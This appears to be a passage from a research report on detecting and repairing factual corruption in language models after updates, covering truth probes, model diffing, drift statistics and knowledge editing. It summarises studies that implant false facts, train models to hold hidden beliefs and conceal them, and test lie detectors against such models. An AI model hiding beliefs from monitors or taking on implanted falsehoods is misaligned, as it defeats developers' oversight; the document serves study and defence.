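None of the four monitors measured factual truth, which is a bigger limitation for this report than the number of models tested. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful however an update changes the model, so a monitor that stops detecting it has failed. But if a truth probe stops scoring "The capital of France is Paris" as true after an update, the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected that the update corrupted this fact in the model.

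Realignment is riskier for a truth monitor for the same reason. If the prompts used to fit the matrix A include the watched facts, A could map the activation of a corrupted fact back to its old position, and the monitor would miss the corruption. A developer should therefore fit A on prompts about other subjects.

### A changed fact or a stale probe

In the example with two entries, the activation of a true statement moved from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.9), and its probability dropped by half. Training on text about Marseille could have caused this by changing the fact. But the update could also have moved the activations of all true statements in the same way, and a probe fitted to the new model would then still score Paris as true. We therefore can't tell from a single reading whether the fact changed or the old probe no longer fits the model.

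The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* illustrates how hard the distinction can be. Its author trained the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3 on generated documents supporting one of three falsehoods, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. The author then used a mass-mean probe to score 40 simple statements on other subjects, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games." For comparison, the author also trained the 8B model on three ordinary collections of text.

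| Training text, 8B model | Mean p(true), true statements | Mean p(true), false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary: travel booking | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary: assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
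| Ordinary: mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The author concludes that false facts made truth less linearly separable, meaning that a linear probe could no longer divide true from false statements as well. Refitting the probe after training did not remove the effect, which is evidence against staleness. The refitted probes also pointed in much the same direction as the originals, with a cosine above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

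Two features of the table weaken the conclusion. Training on ordinary mathematics problems narrowed the gap between the average scores of true and false statements by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 average for the false documents, so unfamiliar text may be enough to narrow it. The gap is also an imperfect measure of separability. If every true statement scored 0.70 and every false one 0.03, the AUC would still be perfect. The training may have brought the true statements closer to the probe's boundary without mixing them with the false ones.

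The post's result for individual facts matters more to a developer who wants to monitor them one by one. Training raised the probe's score for the implanted claim in all six models. In the 3B models, it also shifted the scores for claims on unrelated subjects, which would cause false alarms in a monitor. Those scores shifted less in the 8B models.

Nutter and colleagues applied frozen truth probes to their finetuned models, and the results were ambiguous in the same way. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 84 to 65 (on a scale of 100) after ordinary finetuning, and to 75 after grafting. On Llama 3.3 70B it hardly changed. The Qwen model also became worse at this distinction in its own answers, so the drop was not simply a failure of the probes. But the answers changed by giving made-up things more credibility, while the main change in the probes'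 results was that real things became less credible, falling from 76 to 60 per cent, with made-up things rising only from 45 to 50.

### Why some probes survive

A probe can still work after further training has moved a model's activations substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model and one trained as a chat assistant. The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027, and most of the larger changes were gains.

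Some geometry explains why. If d is the distance between the average scores of two classes, measured in units of their spread, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rotation by an angle θ is the only change and the classes form round clouds, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation d. At 30 degrees that share is 87 per cent, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. Tsatsos's probes did better than this on the reasoning models and kept 88 to 98 per cent. A probe's score depends only on movement along w, and part of the rotation probably took place at right angles to it.

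Duan's figure of 43 per cent and Tsatsos's near-zero losses seem to conflict, because Tsatsos tested descendants that had undergone much heavier training than a small adapter provides. Some of the difference is explained by which property was monitored. Tsatsos fitted his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for his refusal monitor, which was the most stable of his four monitors.

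The position of the reading may explain more. Laubrock moved probes for authorship between base and post-trained models. The probes lost at most 0.15 of d on average at the word pieces of the text being judged. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Tsatsos averaged the last eight word pieces of plain prompts, while Duan used the last word piece of a chat-formatted prompt, which is normally part of the formatting after the user's text. Duan also found larger losses when reading from the response instead of the prompt. A truth monitor would probably last longer if it read from the end of a bare statement than from the point where the model starts to answer. This isn't settled, because Laubrock compared the two positions only for authorship, not for truth.

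Tsatsos found that a probe that transfers to new data may still need a new threshold. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of those in another collection, because the scores had shifted. A classifier given only the prompt's characters also came within 0.03 to 0.20 of the probes' AUC on that second collection. Truth probes should be compared with a text-only classifier too, because one that only counts words can learn that "Paris" and "France" often appear together in true statements.

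### Information that the answer does not use

An activation can contain information that has no influence on the answer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. He fitted probes to predict which answer a prompt called for, using eight checkpoints of six models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.99 after only 1,000 training steps. The AUC of the largest model's own answer scores started near chance and passed 0.90 only at the final checkpoint.

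Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured whether the right answer became more likely, compared with adding a random direction of the same length. The addition had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely in four combinations with early checkpoints and more likely in one other.

In these findings, internal information appeared long before the answers reflected it, which supports using internal monitors for early warning. But if a probe can detect a variable that the answer ignores, it could also still favor Paris by a wide margin while the model tells users that the capital of France is Marseille. Xun's tasks also contrasted answer formats rather than facts about the world, and a near-perfect reading so early suggests that the probes may have picked up simple features of the prompts.

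Laubrock took the direction that separates true from false statements and added it to the activations of OLMo 2 and Apertus. After the first stage of post-training, this moved the models' answers towards the correct one more than control directions did. He found no reliable effect in the base models. The direction's influence on answers therefore seems to depend on the stage of training, so a developer would have to check it again after each update.

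### Whether a truth probe measures belief

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published "Still no lie detector for language models" in *Philosophical Studies* (2025), with a subtitle that refers to both empirical and conceptual roadblocks. They have also written about the standards an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. Later work, including *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), cites both papers.

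A probe may pick up a property that merely accompanies truth in the statements used to fit it. Laubrock fitted probes on plain statements about cities and countries, then applied them to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes' AUC was 0.18 and 0.16. They had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, so they scored the false statement "Bokaro is not in India" as true. After the first stage of post-training, new probes fitted the same way scored 0.69 and 0.98, although no fact about any city had changed. Refitting a probe after an update therefore does not, by itself, guarantee that it measures the same thing as before.

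*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. This would be a particular problem in continual training, because a probe that tracked likelihood would respond to repeated false text and provide no information beyond the log-likelihood difference. Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or likelihood by testing it on common false statements, such as popular misconceptions, and on true statements that people rarely write.

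Other properties can also become mixed up with truth. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined how models that check social media posts respond to the poster's job. The direction for job status stayed largely the same through post-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 to the original, but its relation to the truth direction changed. In the base model, the status direction pointed partly away from "false", and after the first stage of post-training it no longer did. An update could therefore shift a claim's truth score by changing how much the speaker's status affects it. Keeping names and professions out of the watched statements avoids this problem.

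The conceptual objection is that a belief should affect what a model does, and Xun's results show that a variable can be readable from the activations and yet may have no such effect. Someone who wants only a fact monitor can largely avoid this objection by treating a belief as a measurable preference for one answer over another. The monitor's margin then only has to fall when the preference changes and stay level when it doesn't. To test this, a developer could plant false versions of some facts in a trial update, leave other facts alone, and use AUC to measure how well a falling margin distinguishes the planted facts from the rest.

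That reply does not cover cases where a model answers wrongly but still encodes the true fact, which is when an internal reading would be most useful. Cooney and Africa (2026, *Did you lie?*) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on them. The detectors based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse than they had on models that were only following a prompt to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney and Africa conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A fact monitor may face an easier task, because a model corrupted by bad web pages has not learned to hide anything, as their models had.

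A probe with only two outcomes also has no category for a fact the model has forgotten. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". In principle, a forgotten fact would move towards "neither" and a corrupted one towards "false", so a monitor could tell them apart.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

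A changed fact and a stale probe lead to different predictions once a developer looks beyond a single margin.

| Check | If the fact changed | If the probe went stale |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of similar facts that the new text leaves alone | Mostly steady | Fall as well |
| Probe refitted on the updated model, without the watched facts | Margin stays low | Margin recovers |
| Frozen probe after realignment on unrelated prompts | Margin stays low | Margin recovers |
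| Twin model trained on the same text with the facts corrected | Margin falls only in the model trained on false text | Margin falls in both models |
| Log-likelihood difference under several wordings | Usually falls | Mostly steady |

The comparison with similar facts takes the least work. For example, if the margin for the capital of France falls from 3.0 to 1.0, while the average margin for 100 capitals that the new text never mentions falls from 3.0 to 2.6, then 0.4 of the drop is common to all of them and the remaining 1.6 is specific to France.

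Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made a similar comparison using a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first passes an intermediate activation through a fitted matrix approximating the effect of the later layers. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while Qwen3-8B discussed a false claim. In models trained on documents supporting one falsehood, these words faded for that falsehood but still appeared for others. The lens was fitted only on the original model, so it could have stopped working after further training, as a frozen probe can, but then the words would have faded for every falsehood. The researchers wanted a measure based on activations partly because they had also trained one model to stop mentioning where a claim came from. Such training can improve a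 model's answers on a test of belief without changing the belief, which makes tests based on answers alone harder to trust.

The twin model gives the cleanest comparison because both copies undergo equally heavy training on text of the same style and subject. The experiment in the blog post on false facts had no twin, so its result for mathematics problems is hard to interpret. A developer can train a twin only in an experiment, because correcting the text requires a list of its false claims. During a real update, the developer must rely on the other checks, and the comparison with similar facts fails if the new text is wrong about a whole subject. For example, if the text gave false capitals for every country, all the margins would fall together and the probe would appear stale.

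## The case for comparing the model before and after an update

A truth monitor checks only the facts on its list, and the developer has to write that list without knowing which claims in the new text are false. Model diffing doesn't need a list. The developer still has the old version of the model, so a program can run both versions on the same text and record where they differ. Those differences should come from the update. If researchers can describe them in words, a developer could learn that the update changed the model's facts about cake baking without having thought to test for that.

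Researchers can compare a model's activations, outputs or weights before and after an update, although comparing weights mainly helps when someone has deliberately edited a few of them.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations on text that has nothing to do with the update. They run both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the activation at the middle layer for each of the first five word pieces. For each position j they then compute

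δⱼ = average over the texts of (updated activation at j − original activation at j)

Suppose activations have two entries, and an update changes them by (0.5, 0.2), (0.4, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.1) on three texts. The average change is (0.5, 0), because the first entry rose on every text while the changes in the second cancelled out. The average therefore isolates what the update added to the model's processing of all text.

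The next step is to turn δ into words, using either the logit lens or Patchscope, which usually works better here. For Patchscope, the researchers write a short prompt that repeats each word, such as "cat → cat", and leave the last item open. They replace the activation at the open item with a scaled copy of δ, and the model continues the pattern with the word that best fits that activation. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 per cent of the 20 highest-ranked words related to the subject of the training.

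Finally, the researchers add a multiple of δ to the updated model's activations at every position while it answers 20 everyday requests. They use the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. With this addition, a model trained on false baking advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something close to a cake recipe.

Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of them had learned one of five sets of false facts from synthetic documents. The others had trained on harmful advice, a word-guessing game or number sequences that made the model favor cats. The researchers gave each model's results to a GPT-5 agent, which also asked the original and altered versions a few questions and then described the subject of the training. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false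 facts, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 °F.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without it | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent was more than twice as good at naming the general subject and, by the researchers' count, over 30 times as good at finding details. The second ratio is unreliable because it probably depends on one or two lucky guesses. One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so that figure presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model. The 30 per cent figure is more informative, because it means that even with the lens the agent missed most of the details in most of the models.

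### What happens when the update contains other text

All these models had trained on text about one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its error by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the updated activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the old version. The models then predicted the false documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models also predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the constant bias towards the training subject had made their predictions worse on other subjects. The effect on web text was unclear in a Gemma model, because replacing activations in any direction disturbed that model.

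This explanation suggests that adding ordinary text to the 40,000 false documents should remove the trace, and it mostly did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten false documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed text, so its trace weakened partly because the model changed less. But the Qwen and Gemma models lost most of the trace while their learning of the false facts fell much less, so a faint trace is not evidence that a model's facts are intact.

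Real updates are far more mixed than this. When false text is mixed with an equal amount of other text, half the total still supports a single set of falsehoods, whereas false posts made up only 1.76 per cent of Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire corpus. Minder and colleagues also found little or no readable trace in models after broad training as chat assistants, while training on a moderately broad field left a partial one. On this evidence, a developer can use the lens to learn that an update was narrow and what it was about, but the lens would probably not reveal a few false pages in a web crawl.

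The choice of reference text contributes to the problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which examined models trained on the word-guessing game, reports that finetuning moved activations three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral ones. A comparison on neutral text therefore captures only a fraction of the change, but choosing better text requires already knowing what the finetuning was about. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to get more information from neutral text by reading δ at every layer instead of only the middle one, and by using the Jacobian lens as well as the logit lens.

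Comparing outputs seems to work better than comparing activations when false documents are mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the old version's logits from the updated version's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. It lists the 100 word pieces whose logits rose most at each position, then ranks word pieces by how many of the 30,000 lists include them. This count would register a word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million, even if the word never appeared in the model's answers. On a family of Qwen models trained on the false baking advice, the method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, up to two ordinary texts for each false document. However, the test covered only one set of falsehoods in one small model, and a third of the text was false even in the mixture with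 the most ordinary text.

Results also depend on how experimenters build their test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 versions of a small OLMo 2 model with harmless implanted quirks. The logit lens exposed the quirk more often in versions that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Many published test models have lost some of their general ability, so results on them may understate what a comparison could find in a carefully updated model.

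### Crosscoders

An average over thousands of texts blurs together everything an update did. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing, such as baking or polite refusal, and describes the activations of both versions with the same dictionary. For a given word piece it computes

z = TopK[½(E_old x_old + E_new x_new)]

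x̂_old = D_old z, and x̂_new = D_new z

Here x_old and x_new are the two versions' activations. The matrices E_old and E_new convert them into feature strengths, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero. In practice, TopK picks the strongest across a batch of word pieces. The matrices D_old and D_new rebuild each activation from the few features that remain. Training adjusts all four matrices to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones.

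Each feature i has one column in D_old and another in D_new, and their lengths show which version uses it:

Rᵢ = length in D_old / (length in D_old + length in D_new)

A value near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 means only the updated version does. A feature with length 0.1 in the original version and 0.9 in the updated one scores 0.1, so a developer would look at the texts that activate it most strongly to find out what it stands for.

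This score can show differences that don't exist and miss ones that do. Early crosscoders encouraged sparse descriptions with a penalty instead of TopK. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the penalty could shrink a feature's length to zero in one version even though the feature was present there, which made an old feature look new. Missing a real difference is the more serious error for small updates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training rewards features that help rebuild both versions, so the dictionary tends to leave out features that only one of them has.

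As a hypothetical example, if a typical activation has a squared length of 100 and an update moves it by a vector with a squared length of 1, ignoring the update adds at most about 1 to the dictionary's squared error, while failing to describe everything else would add about 100. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, the crosscoder reduces its error more by using them for grammar and common topics.

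Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed for small updates, adds the difference between the versions as a target of its own:

extra error = ‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old) z_Δ‖²

In the example, the shift of 1 now makes up all of this error instead of a hundredth of the total. The researchers reserve a fifth of the dictionary for features that both versions share and exclude that fifth from z_Δ, so shared features can't account for the difference. They also have each version answer general prompts and run both sets of answers through both versions, because a change is easier to see in text that the updated model wrote.

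Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten altered models. They counted a success if one of the top features made sense and changed the model's behaviour when they added or subtracted it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one version).

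Only two of the ten models had implanted false facts, but for one of them, the baking model, the method came close to identifying a specific fact. The strongest feature in that model responded to text containing "cake", "temperature", "450" and "butter". The original model had correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450 °F, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added this feature to it. To check for false alarms, they also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, which shows that the method doesn't report differences between identical models. This check can't test whether the method can find a false fact among the thousands of genuine differences that any large update creates, which is the harder problem for a developer.

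Features may not be necessary for finding broad changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a feature-based method with a simpler one in which a language model reads both versions' outputs and proposes differences. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on bad advice had become harmful, but only the simpler method also detected that it stated incorrect facts. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, and both reported instead that its answers had become shorter and worse.

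### Drift statistics and held-out loss

Some developers want a single number that warns them when an update is going wrong. One candidate is RankMe, which estimates how many directions a model's activations make use of. The developer runs a fixed set of texts through the model and stacks the activations into a matrix with one row per word piece. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of this matrix measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

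RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

(The original definition adds a tiny constant to each pₖ.) Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent of the total and the others for 1 per cent each, RankMe is about 1.2. In research on image models, where the measure originated, damaged models typically collapse onto a few directions, so developers treat a falling value as a warning. The calculation doesn't need labels or a list of facts.

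Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tested whether this reading of RankMe holds for language models. He trained Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 entries, on ordinary instructions and compared it with deliberately damaged copies. He judged the models by held-out loss, the average negative log probability of the next word piece in text reserved for testing, where lower is better. A copy trained repeatedly on the same eight examples for 1,000 steps had a held-out loss of 4.43, 75 per cent higher than the healthy model's 2.53. Its RankMe nevertheless rose, so someone who relied on a fall in RankMe to detect damage would have picked the worst model as the best.

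In a second experiment, all copies went through the same 300 healthy steps before being split up for another 600. The table shows the range across three runs of each kind. The centred version of RankMe subtracts the average activation first.

| Training after the split | Held-out loss | RankMe | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53–2.55 | 755–756 | 813 |
| Eight examples repeated | 3.95–4.60 | 849–862 | 878–887 |
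| Learning rate far too high | 3.14–3.33 | 752–769 | 797–810 |
| Mathematics problems | 2.97–2.99 | 768–770 | 817 |

When the learning rate was too high, the centred version fell in all three runs, while the original rose in two of them. A developer can't fix this by choosing a better threshold, because the direction of the change depends on the kind of damage and on whether the measure is centred.

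Wang then built an alarm that monitored five such statistics for movement in either direction. It detected the damage in all nine trials, within 10 to 60 steps. But an alarm based on held-out loss was at least as fast in eight of them, and in the ninth it was one measurement, or ten steps, slower. The statistical alarm also went off in all three healthy runs, while the loss alarm never did. These false alarms may be partly due to a shortage of data, since Wang had only two healthy runs to set the thresholds for each test. Wang also tested only one very small model. For now, a developer who can compute held-out loss has little reason to rely on drift statistics for early warning, though the direction they move in may help to diagnose what went wrong.

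The alarms can also go off for a change that a developer might well accept. In the mathematics runs, loss on unseen mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to about 1.10, as intended, but the alarms went off because the model had become worse at predicting the ordinary instructions.

### Why a handful of changed facts disappears in an average

Held-out loss is good for detecting broad damage but very poor for detecting changes to single facts. Wang's test text had about 31,000 word pieces, and average loss varied by about 0.01 between healthy runs. His alarm went off when the loss rose three times that amount, or 0.03, above normal, which is an extra 930 summed over the whole text. In the earlier example, the probability of Paris fell to a third of its old value, which adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the summed loss each time Paris is the correct answer. That would have to happen about 850 times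 in the text to set off the alarm. If an update flipped five facts and each came up once, the average loss would rise by less than 0.0002.

Using more text doesn't help much, because it reduces the noise but also dilutes each fact further. RankMe has the same weakness, because its singular values summarise all 31,000 rows at once and a change in five rows hardly changes them. The Activation Difference Lens also averages, and it works on narrow updates only because they shift the activations on every text, including unrelated text. An update that changes only a model's answers about France could leave the average difference close to zero.

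Developers could avoid the dilution by ranking individual changes instead of averaging them. For instance, a program could go through old, reliable text and list the word pieces whose probability fell most between the two versions. A threefold drop for "Paris" would be easier to spot in such a list than in an average, although the list would also include harmless changes in style or wording. None of these studies tried this on corrupted facts.

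### From a subject to a fact

To repair a fact, a developer has to know the question, the false answer and the right one. "Cake baking" supplies none of these, but it makes the search much smaller. The developer can write a few hundred questions about baking, compute the log-likelihood difference in both versions of the model, and look for flips. Used this way, diffing produces the list that the other monitors need.

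Knowing the subject of an update is less useful to the developer than to an outside auditor, who may receive the model without its training text. A company that updates a model on medical papers already knows that the update was about medicine. It needs a method that can pick out the one bad claim from everything else the papers taught the model. Kocher and colleagues tried their method on a Llama model whose trainers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) prefer, and had then taught it to hide those beliefs. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One of the words was "chocolate", but the pass did not reveal the belief itself, which was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them. Beliefs about Spanish answers showed up only when the reference text included other languages.

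Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, came much closer to exact facts by letting the updated model write freely while exaggerating its difference from the old one. They start it off with nothing, or with a single word such as "The", and choose each further word piece according to

score = (1 + β) log P_new − β log P_old

With β = 1, their usual setting, the program doubles the updated model's log probabilities and subtracts the old version's. In the Paris example, the updated model gives Marseille twice the probability of Paris, and doubling the log probabilities squares those odds to four to one. The old version gave Paris twelve times the probability of Marseille, so the subtraction multiplies the odds by 12, to 48 to one in favour of Marseille. To keep the text coherent, the program considers only word pieces at least a tenth as probable as the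 updated model's most probable one.

The researchers used the same adapters as Minder and colleagues. They generated 50 short texts from each of 20 models with false facts and had a language model summarise the texts. On a stricter scale, where a 4 requires at least two specific facts, 16 of the 20 models averaged 4 or more. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42, which means it identified little more than the subject of the false facts. The contrast between versions mattered most in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where the average grade without it was 1.82. A Gemma model with one billion weights averaged 3.71 without the contrast, so text generated from a small model alone will reveal much of its narrow training.

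These texts mixed the implanted facts with incidental details from the training documents. An invented expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the output for all five subjects because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing her name. She was in 0.5 per cent of the baking documents but in 49 per cent of the texts generated from the baking models. The frequency of a claim in the output is therefore a poor guide to how much of the training text supported it, and a developer would have to check every specific claim by other means.

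The method also worked on a model trained on four reasoning datasets at once, identifying all four. But Brzozowski and colleagues leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text to future work. A vague opening leads the model towards whatever the update contained most of, which in a web crawl would rarely be the false claim.

When a comparison recovers a specific claim, the old model can supply the answer that the claim replaced. A developer who finds "450 °F" in the output can ask the old model for the temperature and get 350 °F. The developer then has the information needed for a repair. But if the update correctly replaced an outdated fact, the same procedure would bring back the outdated one.

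## The case for repairing the weights afterwards

Some false claims will get past any filter, and a developer may notice a wrong answer only after the updated model has been in use for weeks. By then the update has also taught the model thousands of things worth keeping. Repeating the update without the false documents would take as much computation as the original, and the developer would have to find those documents first. Supporters of repair therefore want to correct the finished weights, ideally changing only the wrong answer. With this approach, the developer also doesn't have to guess in advance which facts are at risk.

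### Going back to an earlier version

A developer who kept the old weights can restore them. This rollback is certain to bring back the old answer, but it discards everything the model learned from the update. The loss depends on how often the developer updates. Cursor, whose versions can be only hours apart, would lose little, while a developer who updates twice a year could lose months of new knowledge.

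Subtracting an update is useful when other updates have followed it. Suppose a model's weights are θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ after two updates, and the first introduced a false claim. Subtracting Δ₁ leaves θ₀ + Δ₂, which loses everything from the first update but keeps the second. The result is approximate, because Δ₂ came from training a model that already contained Δ₁. Grafting relies on a similar approximation.

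The developer could also keep a share α of an update and subtract the rest. In the earlier example, the log-likelihood difference for Paris and Marseille fell from 2.485 to −0.693. If it changed in proportion to α, it would be 2.485 − 3.178α, and the model would prefer Paris again at any α below 0.78. A new fact whose difference the update had moved from −1 to +1 would stay correct at any α above 0.5, so keeping 70 per cent of the update would get both facts right. But a new fact that had moved only from −2 to +0.4 would need an α above 0.83, so the model would lose it at 70 per cent. Real networks don't respond in exact proportion to α, but the model would probably still lose the facts it had barely learned first.

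A developer who saves checkpoints during an update can lose much less of it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training methods that divide the new text into parts and save a checkpoint after each. If a model reads ten equal parts in order and the false documents are all in the seventh, the developer can return to the checkpoint after the sixth and train on the last four parts again without those documents. This takes 40 per cent of the compute used for the original update and guarantees that the false documents have no influence on the result. To save storage, some versions train and store only small added components, such as adapters. However, the developer must know which documents were false, and the method can't help if training has already finished without leaving suitable checkpoints.

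### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing needs neither the false documents nor old checkpoints. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in 2022. It changes one matrix in one layer.

Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes the activation at each position separately. The block multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a memory that takes in a vector representing a subject, such as France, and returns a vector carrying information about that subject.

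To choose which layer to edit, researchers use a form of activation patching. They add noise to the vectors for the subject's word pieces until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the clean activations one place at a time. In the original experiments, restoring the output of middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the subject's last word piece was especially effective at bringing the answer back, so ROME edits a middle layer.

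The method then needs two vectors. The key k is the vector that enters W at the last word piece of the subject. The value v is an output that would make the model give the desired answer, and the program finds it by adjusting v until that answer becomes probable. The edited matrix is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W_new by k cancels the fraction and gives exactly v.

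The added term has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. In Llama 3 8B, W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. An edit can change all 58.7 million entries, but the 18,432 numbers in that column and row are enough to describe it.

A small example shows how an edit can have side effects. Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The key (1, 0) currently gives (1, 0), and the edit should make it give (1, 3). The formula adds 3 to the lower-left entry of W. The output for (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, stays the same. But the key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the edited direction, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2.6). An edit about France could change answers about another country in the same way. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces the damage by steering the edit away from directions that ordinary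 text uses heavily.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. It calculates a change for each fact, then spreads the changes over several middle layers using a least-squares fit that minimizes the total error across all the facts. AlphaEdit adds protection for existing knowledge by multiplying the planned change Δ by a matrix P that sends the keys of protected facts to zero, or close to it. If P sends a key k₀ exactly to zero, then (W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀, so the output for that fact stays the same.

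### Writing the correct fact back

A developer who finds that an update has changed a model's answer from Paris to Marseille can use any of these methods to change it back. The developer must supply the correct answer, but can often get it from the old model.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tested this kind of repair on facts that earlier edits had changed. They edited 100 facts in each model, then used AlphaEdit to write some of the earlier answers back. Because they assumed the original model was no longer available, they had to estimate those answers. When they restored one fact at a time, the other 99 edits almost always stayed in place.

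Restoring 50 facts at once was riskier. The tests used CounterFact and ZsRE, two standard collections of facts for testing edits. On ZsRE, in a GPT2-XL model edited with ROME, writing the facts back restored 99 per cent of the selected answers, but the model kept its previous answers for only 47 per cent of the other edits. If those other edits had been useful corrections, the repair would have damaged about half of them. Jiang and colleagues attribute such losses to continued editing without information about the earlier edits, and note that the problem is worse when several facts share a subject.

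Repair gets harder as edits accumulate. ROME performed so poorly with 1,000 successive edits that Jiang and colleagues left it out of that experiment. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, the average KL divergence between the edited and original models' next-word probabilities was about 17, compared with 3.8 after 100. An attempt to write back 50 answers after the 1,000 edits restored none of them. The same repair worked better after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. In Llama 3 8B, it restored 62 per cent of the selected answers and left 56 per cent of the other edits in place. In GPT2-XL, the figures were 79 and 89 per cent.

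The next update can also undo an edit, because training can change the same weights again. If the false claim is still in the training text, training will push the model back towards it. A developer would therefore have to test the repaired facts after every update and edit some of them again, which adds to the number of successive edits. An edited model may also answer a direct question correctly but fail to use the corrected fact in related tasks.

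### Counter-training and unlearning

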